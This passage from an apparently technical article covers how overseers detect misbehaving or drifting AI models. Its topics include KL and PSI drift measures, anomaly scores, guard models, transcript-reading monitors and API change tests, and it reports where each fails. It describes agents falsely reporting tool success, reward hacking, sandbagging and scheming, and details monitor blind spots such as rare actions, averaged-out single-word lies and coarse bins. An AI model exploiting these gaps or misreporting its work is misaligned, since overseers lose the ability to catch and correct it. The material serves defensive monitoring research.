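Even an unbiased estimate can look normal in most batches. Suppose a developer samples 100 responses after change A. The chance that at least one contains the destructive command is 1 − 0.999^100, or about 10%. In the other 90% of batches, k1 averages about −0.001 and k3 is practically zero. If the command appears once, k1 averages about 0.068, more than ten times the true KL. With five responses to a prompt, as in Shah and colleagues' runs, the chance of seeing the command is 0.5%.

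This is a bigger problem for monitoring than for the penalty. The policy can earn an undeserved reward for the command only by sampling it, and whenever it does, k1 in the reward penalizes it. But a developer who reads the log between those samples will see no sign of the change.

Exact next-token sums help if choosing a single token leads to the command, because they include that token's probability of 0.001 whether or not the policy samples it. But they cannot show what the policy would do after a prefix that appears in no sample, such as how an agent would behave once it had obtained a password.

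Lost behaviour is even harder to observe. After change B, only about one batch in 10,000 contains a refusal, and if the policy had dropped refusals completely, no batch would. The average of Q/P can still indicate a loss. It should be 1, but in a typical batch after change B it is about 0.90, because 10% of the reference's probability lies on refusals that the batch lacks. The shortfall shows how much probability is missing, but not which behaviour was lost. This check works only for short choices, because for long responses Q/P is usually close to zero even if the policy has lost nothing important.

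Sampling from the reference fills this gap. About ten of every 100 reference responses in the example are refusals, each with a log ratio ln(Q/P) of 11.5. Averaging the log ratios of all the responses estimates the forward KL of 1.06, and the developer can read the refusals to see what the policy has lost. Sampling from the reference also removes the gradient problem. *On numerical issues of divergences between nearly equal distributions* (2026) explains that k1 and k3 with the two distributions swapped give unbiased values and gradients for forward KL, because changing the policy does not change which responses the reference produces.

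Estimating the penalty for a chat model takes a moderate amount of compute. If the reference is fixed, a developer can generate its responses once, store them with their probabilities, and compute their probabilities under each new version of the policy without generating more text. If the reference changes during training, the developer needs fresh samples. For an agent that uses tools, the samples must be complete runs in its environment.

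Reference samples would not reveal change A, because the reference issues the command only once in a million replies. If someone has anticipated the act, the developer can write out the command and compute its probability under both models. This reveals the thousandfold rise without sampling, but only for the exact wording tested.

### What to log during training

A training log should include reverse KL estimated from the policy's samples and forward KL estimated from the reference's samples, both measured against a fixed model. Each value should come with the estimator used, the number of responses, and whether it is a total per response or an average per token. The log should also include whether the penalty is in the reward or the loss, because k3 affects training differently in each.

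The mean alone can miss a rare destructive command. In a batch where the command appears once, the average k1 is only a third of the value for the harmless rewording in change C, and only the largest log ratio makes the command stand out. Developers should save the largest ln(P/Q) among the policy's samples and the largest ln(Q/P) among the reference's, along with the responses that produced them. For long responses, they should also record the largest ratio at a single token, because many small differences can add up to a large total. A sampled maximum can only understate the true one, so a low value does not rule out a rare act that the batch missed.

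## Flagging a single output as anomalous

A divergence compares whole distributions, so to judge a single output, a monitor gives it a score and flags it if the score passes a threshold. A developer who saves the responses with the largest probability ratios is already scoring outputs individually.

### What each score compares

| Score | Comparison | What the overseer needs |
|---|---|---|
| Surprisal, −ln Q(y) | The output with what the reference usually writes | The reference's probabilities |
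| Log ratio, ln( P(y)/Q(y) ) | Two models' probabilities for the same output | Both models' probabilities |
| KL from a class template or the uniform distribution | A classifier's prediction with its usual predictions, or with a blind guess | A classifier with a few categories |
| Mahalanobis distance | A model's activations for the output with those for trusted outputs | Access to activations and a set of trusted outputs |

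Surprisal rises with length, so monitors usually average it over tokens. The exponential of that average is the perplexity. The log ratio depends less on length because tokens to which the two models assign the same probability add nothing. Its average over the policy's outputs is the reverse KL.

One score is the KL from a classifier's prediction to the uniform distribution, which for K categories equals ln K minus the prediction's entropy. A value near zero means that the classifier is close to guessing. Another score is the KL from the prediction to the nearest template, where a template is the average prediction for trusted examples of one category. Suppose a classifier sorts messages into refunds, deliveries and complaints, and its predictions for trusted refund requests average 0.90, 0.08 and 0.02. A new message that gets 0.90, 0.02 and 0.08 is as far from uniform as the refund template,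 at 0.72 nats. But it is 0.083 nats from that template, because most of the remaining probability went to complaints rather than deliveries. Both scores work less well on next-token predictions, since a sentence can often continue in dozens of reasonable ways.

The Mahalanobis distance is

d(a) = √( (a − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (a − μ) ),

where a is the list of activations for the output, μ is the average list for trusted outputs, and the matrix Σ records how much the activations vary, separately and together. Distances count for more in directions where trusted outputs hardly vary. A shift of 2 in a direction with a standard deviation of 4 gives a distance of 0.5, while a shift of 1 in a direction with a standard deviation of 0.1 gives 10. Half the squared distance equals the KL between two normal distributions with spread Σ, one centred on a and the other on μ. *Trust The Typical* (2026) found that this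 distance separated 10,000 safe texts from 2,000 toxic ones far better than ordinary straight-line distance did.

### The best test when both distributions are known

An overseer who knows both the trusted distribution Q and the distribution B of bad outputs can flag an output y when B(y)/Q(y) exceeds a threshold. Jerzy Neyman and Egon Pearson proved in 1933 that no test with the same false-alarm rate catches more bad outputs.

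Flagging output y adds Q(y) to the false-alarm rate and B(y) to the share of bad outputs caught. To catch the most bad outputs within a limit on false alarms, the overseer should first flag the outputs with the highest ratio of B to Q. In the earlier example, the reference issues the destructive command once in a million replies. If a compromised assistant issued it half the time, the ratio would be 500,000, and flagging the command alone would catch half of the bad outputs at a false-alarm rate of one in a million.

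A monitor that uses the policy as B has the best test of whether an output came from the policy or the reference, but that test doesn't measure harm. The monitor flags the destructive command first after change A, but flags the harmless rewording first after change C. After change B, it has almost nothing to flag, because a missing refusal is not an output. Detecting that loss requires comparing whole samples over time.

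Usually nobody knows B. Flagging outputs with a low Q(y) is the same as using the ratio test with a B that gives every output equal probability, as if a misbehaving system wrote random text. This uses up the allowed false alarms on outputs that are rare but harmless. If the reference answers in Swahili once in ten million replies, a low-probability rule flags that answer before the destructive command. One such answer adds almost nothing to the false-alarm rate, but so many harmless replies are this rare that together they are common.

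*Your Finetuned Large Language Model is Already a Powerful Out-of-distribution Detector* (2024) also rejects the uniform distribution, which does not represent any coherent language, and instead uses a pretrained language model to represent text in general. To decide whether a document is a legal text, for example, the method takes the ratio between the document's probability under a model fine-tuned on legal texts and its probability under the original model. A rare word lowers both probabilities, so it has less effect on the ratio. But the pretrained model is still a guess at B, and a harmful legal document could get the same score as a harmless one.

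### When foreign data get a higher likelihood

A test that flags low likelihood can miss even data of a completely different kind from the training data. In *Do Deep Generative Models Know What They Don't Know?* (2018), Eric Nalisnick and colleagues trained generative models on CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs of animals and vehicles. The models gave higher likelihoods to photographs of house numbers from another set, SVHN, than to CIFAR-10 photographs. For one type of model, the paper's analysis showed that the effect would persist whatever parameter values training produced.

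*Entropic Issues in Likelihood-Based OOD Detection* (2021) notes that the failure occurs particularly when the foreign data are "simpler" than the training data. *Deep Generative Models Strike Back!* (2019) repeats the explanation that the foreign data can have the same average as the training data but a lower variance. For example, suppose the model is a normal distribution in 1,000 dimensions with a standard deviation of 1 in each. Its own samples have an average log density of about −1,419, while foreign data with the same centre and a standard deviation of 0.5 average about −1,044. The foreign data score 375 nats higher because they lie closer to the centre, where the density is highest but the model's own samples almost never fall.

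Text can behave the same way. Suppose that at every position a reference gives one token a probability of 0.6 and 40 others 0.01 each. A reply of 100 tokens then has an average surprisal of 215 nats, with a standard deviation of about 20. A reply that repeats the likeliest token 100 times has a surprisal of only 51 nats. No other reply of that length is more probable, yet the reference would produce this one less than once in 10^22 tries. A monitor that flags only high surprisal would give this broken reply the lowest possible anomaly score.

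*Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa and colleagues, 2019) proposed comparing an input's likelihood with the range of likelihoods that the model gives to trusted data, so that an unusually high likelihood also counts as evidence of an anomaly. The test detected out-of-distribution data in several of the difficult cases. It would also catch the repeated token, whose surprisal is eight standard deviations below average, but not a harmful reply with an ordinary surprisal.

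### Detectors on language models

Distance scores have detected changes of subject very well. *Is Fine-tuning Needed?* (2023) reported near-perfect detection of text from a new domain, using distances in the internal representations of a pretrained language model. Harmful text is harder to detect because it often shares its subject and style with harmless text.

*Local Sparsity Enables Unsupervised LLM Safety Detection* (Chen, Kur and colleagues, 2026) measures how much worse detection gets when the detector has no harmful examples to learn from. The researchers scored the activations of six models on requests for harmful content, hateful language and adversarial attacks. The table shows the share of unsafe cases that each detector caught at a 5% false-alarm rate. The probe is a simple classifier trained on labelled safe and unsafe examples, while the other two detectors learned from safe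 examples only.

| Model | Mahalanobis | Local features | Probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2 1.5B | 26.4% | 35.9% | 87.6% |
| Ministral 8B | 45.8% | 68.5% | 96.4% |
| Llama 3 8B | 40.9% | 45.0% | 90.5% |
| Qwen3 8B | 45.8% | 58.1% | 95.7% |
| GPT-oss 20B | 42.1% | 71.9% | 94.8% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 64.1% | 64.2% | 94.2% |

The local-features method, one of two that Chen and colleagues propose, groups safe examples into clusters and learns which internal features matter in each. A new output gets a high anomaly score if the features of the nearest cluster can't reproduce the output's activations. The method outperformed the Mahalanobis distance for every model, though barely for Gemma, but the probe did far better than both in every case.

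Unfamiliar harmless text seriously weakened detection. When Chen and colleagues added two new sources of it to the test, the simpler of their two methods had an AUROC (the chance that a random harmful example scores higher than a random harmless one) of 0.265 to 0.750 across the six models. Three of the values were below 0.5, which is chance level. Adjusting the scores separately for each cluster, using 1% of the unsafe data and 1% of the new harmless data, raised AUROC to at least 0.96. However, this adjustment requires examples of the harm, and the method was supposed to work without them.

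The probe's lead comes from a test on kinds of harm it had seen in training. Feng, Srivastava and colleagues (2026), in *Benchmarking and Improving Monitors for Out-Of-Distribution Alignment Failure in LLMs*, tested monitors on failures that their developers had not foreseen. Existing safety classifiers have learned from most known failures, so the researchers trained their own classifiers on a restricted dataset and tested them on seven kinds of failure missing from it, including jailbreaks, extreme flattery, scheming and lies about tool use. The table gives detection rates for monitors based on Gemma 2 9B, with thresholds set to flag 1% of familiar safe conversations. A guard model is a classifier trained to recognize unsafe conversations.

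| Monitor | Familiar failures caught | Unforeseen failures caught | Harmless Swahili flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Guard model | 90.8% | 38.8% | 0.0% |
| Five guard models | 90.3% | 37.1% | 0.0% |
| Guard + perplexity | 91.1% | 43.1% | 10.9% |
| Guard + Mahalanobis | 91.3% | 44.8% | 98.4% |
| Guard + both | 91.1% | 45.7% | 97.8% |

The guard model caught less than half as many unforeseen failures as familiar ones, and adding the anomaly scores recovered only a small part of the difference. But a guard model with 1.5 billion parameters and the added scores did at least as well as one about 20 times larger without them. The gains were uneven across types of failure. Using both scores raised detection of jailbreaks from 46.3% to 70.0%, but no monitor caught 20% of the lies about tool use or 20% of the insecure code.

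Monitors that used Mahalanobis distance flagged 98.4% of harmless conversations in Swahili. Adding 20 such conversations to the trusted examples cut this rate to 7.6% without lowering average detection. This fix is easy once the overseer has noticed a particular kind of harmless novelty, but the next unfamiliar language or subject could cause the same problem.

### A false report and a reply in Swahili

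The lies about tool use are a good example of harmful output in ordinary wording. *From Confident Closing to Silent Failure* (2026) examined 1,730 failed runs by AI agents on a benchmark that includes airline and retail tasks. Depending on the model, the agent still reported success in 13% (GPT-5.2) to 79% (Qwen3-Max-Thinking) of its failed runs.

Suppose the company's assistant tries to back up a folder, the tool returns an error, and the assistant writes "The backup is complete." This sentence appears in trusted conversations every day. In another conversation, a backup succeeds and the assistant correctly says so in Swahili, a language it has rarely used.

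Each conversation has 200 tokens, with an average surprisal of 2 nats per token in English and 4 in Swahili. After an error, an honest reference would write "complete" with probability 0.01, and the policy writes it with probability 0.5. The two models assign the same probabilities to everything else. For the Mahalanobis distance, assume that the false report differs from trusted replies by 1 in a direction that represents agreement with the tool's result, where the standard deviation is 0.5. Assume also that the Swahili reply differs by 6 in a direction that represents language, where the standard deviation is 1.

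| Score | False report | Swahili reply |
|---|---|---|
| Average surprisal per token | 2.01 | 4.00 |
| Mahalanobis distance | 2 | 6 |
| Log ratio, honest reference | 3.9 | 0 |
| Log ratio, reference that lies equally often | 0 | 0 |

Surprisal and Mahalanobis distance both rank the harmless reply as more anomalous than the false report. The one suspicious word in the false report has a surprisal of 4.6 nats, but averaging over 200 tokens hides it. Feng and colleagues saw this dilution in their tests, where perplexity detected flattery well, which affects many tokens, but did poorly on lies about tool use, which affect few.

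The Mahalanobis distance could still catch the lie. If trusted replies almost always agreed with the tool's result, the standard deviation in that direction might be 0.1, and the false report's distance would be 10. This works only if the activations represent the disagreement and the trusted examples contain no similar lies.

The log ratio ranks the two correctly because both models assign equally low probability to Swahili. It fails if the reference has the same fault as the policy. An overseer who uses it therefore needs another way to find bad behaviour that was already in the reference.

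### Outputs produced for unusual reasons

Mechanistic anomaly detection looks for outputs that a model produced by an unusual internal process, even if the outputs look normal. An assistant might say that a backup is complete because the tool reported success, or because saying so usually gets approval. If these reasons involve different internal computations, a detector trained on the first might flag the second.

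In *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025) tested the idea by fine-tuning Mistral 7B and Llama 3.1 8B to answer correctly when a prompt contained a name from Alice's group and to use a faulty rule of thumb when it contained a name from Bob's group. They trained the detectors only on easy questions with names from Alice's group, then tested them on hard questions with new names from both groups. Most of the detection scores they compared were higher on an earlier version of the task that used only the names Alice and Bob, probably because a detector could succeed by recognizing the name.

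The table gives the average AUROC over the detectors for four of the tasks.

| Task | Mistral 7B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|
| Addition | 0.86 | 0.93 |
| Multiplication | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| City populations | 0.91 | 0.49 |
| Sentiment of a text | 0.49 | 0.53 |

On addition, the best detectors separated the two kinds of answer perfectly. On sentiment, the average detector did no better than chance with either model, although Llama had learned to treat the two groups of names differently. No detector worked across all models and tasks.

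Even when the faulty rule gave the correct answer, so that the output was the same either way, the Mahalanobis detector had an average AUROC of 0.83 for Mistral and 0.75 for Llama. A model's activations therefore contain some information about how it reached its answer.

Johnston and colleagues also tried more elaborate descriptions of the internal process, such as estimates of how much replacing the activations of each attention head, a small component of the network, would change the answer. EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update* reports that such methods did not consistently beat detectors that used activations alone, and that judging whole batches worked better than judging single examples. In EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, the distance between the average activations for the two groups explained detection performance well, and that distance was smaller in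 Llama. If the two processes produce similar activations, changing the distance formula will do little to separate them.

Later work reports better results in a narrower setting. *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection via Functional Attribution* (2026) tested its three detectors on backdoors, hidden patterns in an image that trigger a wrong classification, and reported AUROCs of 0.968 to 0.997 on CIFAR-10. These fell to 0.878 to 0.931 when 5% of the trusted images contained the same trigger. Trusted images with a different trigger made almost no difference. An overseer should therefore worry most about trusted data that already contain the behaviour the detector is meant to find.

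*Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) compares two models by their internal activations. It fine-tunes a reference model on ordinary prompts until its activations match those of the suspect model. The reference does not learn the hidden behaviour because those prompts never trigger it. A large gap between the two models' activations on a new prompt therefore suggests that the suspect model is doing something it does not do on ordinary prompts. Like the log ratio, this gap should stay small for a prompt that is merely rare, as long as the reference handles it as the suspect model does.

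### Models that read transcripts

A reader who saw the tool's error would recognize the false backup report at once and would have no reason to flag the Swahili reply. Laboratories can have another model do this reading. OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) lists four layers of internal monitoring: activation probes, a model-based reviewer, an investigative agent and an automated investigation. People respond to the findings. The list includes no layer for likelihoods or distances from normal behaviour, although probes use the same activations as the Mahalanobis distance. OpenAI's *Misalignment monitoring* describes a monitor that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions in consequential situations, such as destructive changes, and can stop a conversation. OpenAI warns that the monitor can miss problems and flag legitimate activity.

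In tests on agents, such readers have done much better than fixed rules. In *StepShield* (2026), a model acting as judge caught 95.4% of rogue runs and wrongly flagged 5.6% of harmless ones. Rules that searched for suspicious patterns caught 86% of rogue runs but flagged 78% of harmless ones. Because only 8.1% of the runs in the test were rogue, about 60% of the judge's alerts were correct, compared with 9% of the rules' alerts.

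Hall and Thompson (2026), in *How reliably can AI audit AI?*, tested recent models on agent transcripts that people had labelled. At a 5% false-alarm rate, the best models caught nearly all reward hacking and about 80% of sandbagging, in which an agent hides what it can do. Hall and Thompson consider this good enough for estimating how common misbehaviour is, but not when an overseer must catch nearly every case.

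Reading is also expensive. Hall and Thompson describe how METR, an independent evaluator, used AI to investigate a July 2026 break-in by OpenAI agents and spent roughly $400,000 analysing about 1,300 transcripts and a message board with 1.2 million file fragments. METR also found that one of its reading models often uncritically adopted the viewpoint of the agent it was reviewing.

If an overseer can already describe a failure, using a probe to look for it takes less compute. Goodfire's *Models know when they’re reward hacking* (2026) derives a direction in activation space from simple examples of code and reports that probes for this direction caught reward hacking that models reading the agents' reasoning had missed. Goodfire sells interpretability tools, so it has a commercial interest in the result.

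*Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage* (Sheahan, 2026) describes using reasoning models to find failures that nobody has thought of by looking for signs of trouble in how users respond. A user who later finds no backup and complains would expose the false report, but only after the damage. An anomaly score is available immediately and takes little compute, so an overseer can use it to choose extra transcripts for a model to read. At a million replies a day, a 1% false-alarm rate would flag about 10,000 harmless ones.

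## Monitoring a deployed model for drift

An overseer has to compare a recent batch of traffic with an earlier one to notice lost behaviour, such as the refusals in change B. Most drift monitors compare counts and samples from a log instead of the models' own probabilities.

### Inputs, outputs and the relation between them

Input drift is a change in what users ask, and output drift is a change in the mix of replies. The relation between inputs and outputs can also drift, which can mean either of two things for a language model.

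The policy itself can drift, meaning that the likelihood of each reply to a given prompt changes. An overseer can measure this without labels by sending the same test prompts again or by comparing replies to similar prompts. The relation between a prompt and the correct reply can also drift. If the company shortens its refund period, a previously correct answer becomes wrong even though the prompts and replies look the same as before. No divergence computed from the log can detect this. Seldon's *Drift Detection* explains that overseers can track performance directly if they have the correct answers, but need unsupervised methods if they don't.

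Monitoring inputs and outputs separately can miss a change in the policy. Suppose 10% of prompts are harmful, and the assistant refuses all of those and no others. After an update, it answers every harmful prompt and refuses one harmless prompt in nine. The overall refusal rate is still 0.9 × 1/9 = 10%, so any divergence computed on the prompts alone, or on the refusal rate alone, is zero. The change appears only when the overseer looks at prompts and replies together, because

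KL(prompts and replies) = KL(prompts) + average KL(replies given the prompt).

The opposite mistake is to flag a change in the policy when only the mix of prompts has changed. If the share of harmful prompts doubles, refusals double too. Computing the output measures separately for each kind of prompt avoids both mistakes.

### Choosing a baseline and features

The first step is to choose a baseline. Google Cloud's *Introduction to Model Monitoring* describes two options, the training data and earlier production data. For an assistant, a sensible baseline is data from a period soon after testing that is long enough to include weekdays and weekends.

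The baseline should stay fixed. Google Cloud's *Monitor features* describes a monitor that compares each snapshot with the previous one, which makes slow changes hard to see. If refusals start at 10% of replies and that rate falls by a tenth every week, it reaches 1.2% after 20 weeks, but no weekly drop exceeds one percentage point.

Next, the overseer has to reduce each reply to a few features, because long replies almost never repeat word for word. Common choices are the reply's length, whether it is a refusal, which tools it calls, and its embedding. A feature reveals only the changes that affect it. For example, tracking length would not show that a model had stopped refusing if its refusals were as long as its ordinary answers, and counting tool calls would not show a switch from a safe command to a destructive one.

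### The population stability index

The population stability index (PSI) is a popular drift measure for features that the overseer has sorted into bins. If bin i contains a share Qᵢ of the baseline and a share Pᵢ of the recent data, then

PSI = Σ (Pᵢ − Qᵢ) ln( Pᵢ/Qᵢ ).

Multiplying out the bracket gives

PSI = Σ Pᵢ ln( Pᵢ/Qᵢ ) + Σ Qᵢ ln( Qᵢ/Pᵢ ) = KL(P ‖ Q) + KL(Q ‖ P).

PSI is therefore the sum of forward and reverse KL, computed on bins. By a common rule of thumb, a PSI below 0.1 means the feature is stable, and one above 0.25 means it has changed substantially. The table applies this rule to the three changes, with one bin for each of the four outputs.

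| Change | Reverse KL | Forward KL | PSI | Reading |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: rare command | 0.0059 | 0.0010 | 0.007 | Stable |
| B: lost refusals | 0.108 | 1.06 | 1.17 | Substantial change |
| C: rewording | 0.208 | 0.208 | 0.42 | Substantial change |

The harmless rewording sets off the alarm, and the thousandfold rise in destructive commands does not. The command would have to reach about 1.1% of replies, or nearly 11,000 a day at a million queries a day, before PSI passed 0.1. PSI is much better at detecting the lost refusals, because it includes forward KL. (These values use exact probabilities. PSI computed from a log also varies by chance.)

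Empty bins also cause a problem, because PSI becomes infinite as soon as a reply falls into a bin that was empty in the baseline. A baseline of 10,000 replies would almost certainly contain no destructive commands, so one later command would be enough. The usual fix is to replace the zero with a small constant, but the result then depends on that constant. If the next 10,000 replies include ten destructive commands, their bin adds 0.0021 to PSI with a constant of 0.0001 and 0.016 with a constant of one in ten billion, both well below 0.1.

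### How merging bins hides a change

Merging two bins never increases an f-divergence and may reduce it to zero. If both wordings of the answer share a bin, PSI for change C falls to zero, which is probably what the overseer wants. But if answers and refusals share a bin called "text replies", PSI for change B falls from 1.17 to zero as well.

The monitor can also miss change A this way. Suppose the assistant issues ordinary server commands in 5% of its replies, and the monitor counts all commands together. The destructive ones then raise the total from 5% to 5.1%, and PSI is about 0.00002 instead of 0.007.

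Numerical features raise the same problem, because someone has to choose the boundaries between bins. Google Cloud's monitor divides the range of values into equal intervals. With ten intervals and a longest reply of 2,000 tokens, every reply of up to 200 tokens falls in the first interval, so a short refusal and a medium-length answer count as the same. Boundaries that put an equal share of the baseline in each bin would separate them better.

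### Measures that need no bins

The Kolmogorov–Smirnov (K-S) test compares two samples of a numerical feature without binning. Its statistic is

D = max |F_P(z) − F_Q(z)|,

where F(z) is the share of values at or below z. The test then asks how often chance alone would produce a D this large.

To compare K-S with other measures, suppose the destructive command has 5 tokens, a refusal 12, an answer 40 and a reworded answer 42. In the next table, K-S and Wasserstein distance are calculated from these lengths. The JS row treats the four outputs as categories and gives the Jensen-Shannon distance, the square root of the JS divergence.

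| Measure | A: rare command | B: lost refusals | C: rewording |
|---|---|---|---|
| JS distance | 0.019 | 0.19 | 0.23 |
| K-S statistic | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.30 |
| Wasserstein distance, in tokens | 0.035 | 2.8 | 0.6 |

K-S depends on how many replies cross a given length, not on how far they move. It therefore gives change C the highest value, although the two wordings differ by only two tokens. Wasserstein distance multiplies the share of replies that move by how far they move, so the lost refusals score more than four times as high as the rewording. All three measures give the rare command the lowest value.

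Maximum mean discrepancy (MMD) also needs no bins, and it can compare embeddings, which have too many dimensions for K-S to handle at once. With the similarity scores used earlier, MMD was almost equal for changes B and C and about a hundred times lower for A. It becomes slow on large samples because it compares every pair of outputs.

### Default settings in common tools

Monitoring tools come with default measures and thresholds, and an overseer who does not change them relies on the vendor's choice. The table gives the defaults from Evidently AI's *Customize Data Drift*, Google Cloud's documentation for Vertex AI and AWS's *Schema for Constraints (constraints.json file)*, which covers Amazon SageMaker. The L-infinity distance is the largest change in any one category's share.

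| Tool | Numerical features | Categories | Alarm |
|---|---|---|---|
| Evidently, up to 1,000 baseline rows | K-S test | Chi-squared test, or Z-test for two categories | p-value below 0.05 |
| Evidently, more than 1,000 rows | Wasserstein distance, normed | JS distance | 0.1 or more |
| Vertex AI | JS divergence | L-infinity | Above 0.3 |
| SageMaker | K-S statistic | L-infinity | Above 0.1 |

None of these defaults would detect change A in a large log. With the four outputs as categories, Evidently's JS distance flags both B and C. The L-infinity distance is 0.001 for A, just under 0.10 for B and 0.30 for C. SageMaker's default would therefore flag C but narrowly miss B, while C, the rewording, is exactly at Vertex AI's threshold.

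The choice of feature can reverse these results. If the overseer monitors reply length instead and divides the Wasserstein distance by the baseline's standard deviation of about 8.6 tokens, the values are 0.004, 0.32 and 0.07. Only the lost refusals, at 0.32, exceed an alarm threshold of 0.1.

For raw text, Evidently trains a classifier to tell recent texts from baseline ones. With more than 1,000 texts, it reports drift if the classifier's AUROC is above 0.55. The best possible classifier could reach 0.501 for change A, 0.565 for B and 0.665 for C.

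Evidently AI warns in its documentation that its default tests ignore empty values, so a model that starts returning blank replies could appear stable unless the overseer tests for blanks separately. AWS's *Schema for Violations (constraint_violations.json file)* describes a separate SageMaker check for categories absent from the baseline. That check would suit a previously unseen command, but its default threshold is also 0.1, far above the command's share of replies.

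### Early tests on images

Many of these methods predate language models. In *Failing Loudly*, Rabanser, Günnemann and Lipton (2018) compared them on two sets of small images, MNIST and CIFAR-10. They altered one batch of images, for example by adding noise, rotating images or removing some images of one class. Then they reduced each image to a few numbers and tested whether the altered batch differed from an unaltered one.

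The best method reduced each image to the ten output probabilities of an ordinary image classifier, then ran a K-S test on each probability, with a stricter threshold to account for running ten tests. It detected 47% of the shifts with 50 images from the altered batch, 70% with 1,000 and 79% with 10,000. The best version of MMD detected 61% with 1,000 images.

Removing images from one class, the closest equivalent to losing refusals, was hard to detect. The K-S method detected 7% of these shifts with 200 images, 40% with 1,000 and 70% with 10,000. Shifts that affected only a tenth of the images were also harder to detect than those that affected all of them.

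Rabanser and colleagues also found a significant difference between MNIST's official training and test sets. The sixes in the training set lean slightly to the right. To check whether a shift is harmful, they propose training a classifier to recognize the new data, having someone label the examples it scores as most typical, and measuring the original model's accuracy on those. Their check classed the MNIST shift as harmless. An overseer of an assistant could do something similar by reading the replies most typical of the new batch.

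### Testing whether two language models are the same

*Model Equality Testing* (Gao, Liang and Guestrin, 2024) applies MMD to models that users can reach only through a company's interface. The user collects replies from the company's model and from a trusted copy, then tests whether both samples could have come from the same distribution. The kernel, or similarity score, counts the positions where two replies have the same token.

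The researchers tried the test on models they had compressed or watermarked. With 25 prompts and an average of ten replies per prompt, it detected a median of 77.4% of the changes at a 5% false-alarm rate. Tests that counted only exact matches between whole replies needed more samples, because a small sample may not contain the same long reply twice. The researchers also checked 31 commercial versions of Llama models in the summer of 2024 and found that 11 differed from the weights Meta had released. One company's Llama-3 8B was about as far from the original as GPT-3.5-Turbo was.

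A large distance did not always mean worse performance. On a programming test, differences in MMD explained only 39% of the variation in accuracy differences. Two models could get similar scores but fail in different ways, with one writing incorrect code and the other writing nonsense.

The kernel also ignores how tokens combine, as Gao and colleagues acknowledge. For a given prompt, it compares only how common each token is at each position. Suppose the reference writes "Delete drafts" half the time and "Keep invoices" the other half. If a new model writes "Delete invoices" and "Keep drafts" equally often, every word is as common in its position as before, so MMD is zero even though the model now deletes the wrong files. Conversely, if a model starts opening every reply with "Sure", all the later words move along one position and MMD may be large.

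*Auditing Black-Box LLM APIs with a Rank-Based Uniformity Test* (Zhu, Ye and colleagues, 2025) uses ranks instead of a kernel. According to *DiFR* (2025), the auditor takes one reply from the service and about 100 from a trusted copy for each prompt, and ranks them by how the trusted copy scores their tokens. If the models are the same, the service's reply is equally likely to land at any rank. Zhu and colleagues designed the test to avoid recognizable query patterns, because a dishonest provider could send suspected tests to the genuine model.

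### Watching continuously at low cost

Regular checks need to be cheap. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that sends a model the single letter "x" and requests one token of output with its log-probabilities. These vary slightly between identical requests, so the method averages them over several requests and tests whether the averages have changed.

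An evaluation of a new method for detecting model changes used 290 altered versions of five small models, some with only one step of fine-tuning. The method distinguished altered models from the originals with an average AUROC of 0.915, compared with 0.878 for a multiple-choice benchmark and 0.670 for Gao and colleagues' test, which uses maximum mean discrepancy (MMD). At GPT-4.1 prices, a year of hourly checks would cost $0.14 with the new method, $332 with the benchmark and $146 with the MMD test.

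The researchers monitored 189 commercial endpoints (individual models served by individual companies) for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes. Two of the companies they contacted replied but would not share details, so most of these cases lack confirmation. The method also needs log-probabilities, and only 23% of the endpoints they could reach on the marketplace OpenRouter provided them.

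*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) describes a way to detect changes from a model's output tokens alone. At temperature zero, a model should always choose its most likely token, but for some prompts two tokens are practically tied and the output varies. A tiny change in the model can break the tie. If the two tokens were equally common before the change and only one appears afterwards, the total variation is 0.5. With five such prompts and three replies to each, the method reached an AUROC of 0.9, and hourly checks cost $2.20 a year. The best result for MMD was 0.88, at $67 a year.

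In a 23-day trial on 53 endpoints, the method found eight lasting changes. One matched a public notice from Together AI, which had redirected requests for one Mistral model to another. Total variation works well here because the researchers chose prompts for which a small change in the model produces a large change in output. It is still a poor measure of rare acts in ordinary traffic.

An overseer could use such a test to notice an update that had caused change A before any destructive command appeared in the log. The test would not show what the update had done, or whether the cause was new weights, new software or different hardware. Chauvin and colleagues recommend log-probability tracking as a first check that prompts a fuller investigation.

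### Allowing for honest changes

A sensitive test can also flag honest providers, who may choose different temperatures, discourage repetition or add their own system prompts. *API-TAIL* (2026) requires a test to allow for these differences and still detect a provider that secretly sends some requests to a cheaper model.

With that allowance, adapted versions of the MMD and rank tests detected none of the main substitutions when 10% of 200 short replies came from another model. *API-TAIL*'s own method scores how improbable each reply is under the claimed model. It adjusts the temperature until the average score is normal, then counts the replies that are still very improbable. It detected the main substitutes 33% to 100% of the time across four set-ups and wrongly flagged honest endpoints at most 6.9% of the time. But with ordinary user settings, it never detected 10% substitution by an older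 version of the same model running on the developer's own platform, and it detected 25% substitution only 7% of the time. When another provider served that older version, the method detected 10% substitution in 69% of tests. The method requires the claimed model's weights.

MMD can miss rare misbehaviour because it compares averages, in which a few odd replies have little weight. Counting extreme replies gives the odd ones more weight, but it could still miss a harmful reply in ordinary wording.

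Monitoring actions is another way to ignore harmless changes in wording. *AgentProv* (Wang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) offers a model several tools that do the same job, such as three calendars, and records which one it picks, with 50 tries on each of 20 tasks. The kernel scores two choices as 1 if they are the same tool on the same task and 0 otherwise, so MMD squared is the sum of the squared differences in the tools' shares.

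The test distinguished all 630 pairs of the 36 models. When three system prompts were added to each of five otherwise unchanged models, the tool test raised a false alarm in one of the 15 cases, compared with ten for MMD on text and eight for the rank test. Even a system prompt of one space set off MMD on text for three of the five models.

A test that ignores system prompts is useful for identifying a model but less useful for overseeing its behaviour. Chauvin and colleagues note three incidents in 2025 in which users of Grok on X received a model with a modified system prompt. An overseer would want an alarm each time. An agent's choices between equivalent calendars are also weak evidence of whether it will choose a destructive tool over a safe one, so the overseer should add tasks that offer that choice.

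The tool test is weak at detecting partial changes. It detected the substitution when GPT-4o-mini secretly handled 60% of the requests meant for GPT-4o, but not when it handled 50%.

### Drift in agents at work

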